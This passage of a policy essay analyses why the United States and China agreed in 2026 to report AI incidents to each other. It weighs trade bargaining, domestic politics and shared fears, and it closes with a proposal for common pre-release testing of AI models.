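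Trade bargaining may explain why the two sides talked in September, but not why they settled on reporting accidents. The same officials negotiated AI and tariffs, and the September summit also produced a two-month extension of the trade truce, a plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a Chinese plan to import American coal. AI came seventh on Beijing's list of eight results. China may have accepted an American proposal on AI partly to keep the trade talks friendly. But if Beijing had wanted large concessions in return for its cooperation, it would probably have insisted on discussing chip controls, and it could have refused to talk about AI in Shenzhen after the new restrictions.

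Domestic politics may explain why the agreements are so vague. Both leaders benefit from a successful summit, and undefined guardrails offend few people at home. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from three summits in 2026, while Xi had strengthened his position in the world. Trump still called the ceremony in Shenzhen a victory. Neither leader took a political risk like Gorbachev's troop cuts. This explanation fits Shenzhen better than it fits the incident channel, which has a practical use and which Bessent had proposed before Xi arrived.

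Fear of terrorists, criminals and runaway agents is harder to separate from the theory, because shared danger is one of the theory's own conditions for cooperation. Bessent named these threats. If they are the main reason for the talks, the two governments could work together against them without becoming more willing to restrain themselves. However, Bessent also said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", so fear of each other played some part. In the same week that he praised the military agreement, he called for American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

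Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. That may be a harder test of cooperation. Sharing advice about testing would require little of either country, but a common requirement to finish certain tests before release would delay new models. A country whose companies waited while the other's did not would fall behind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
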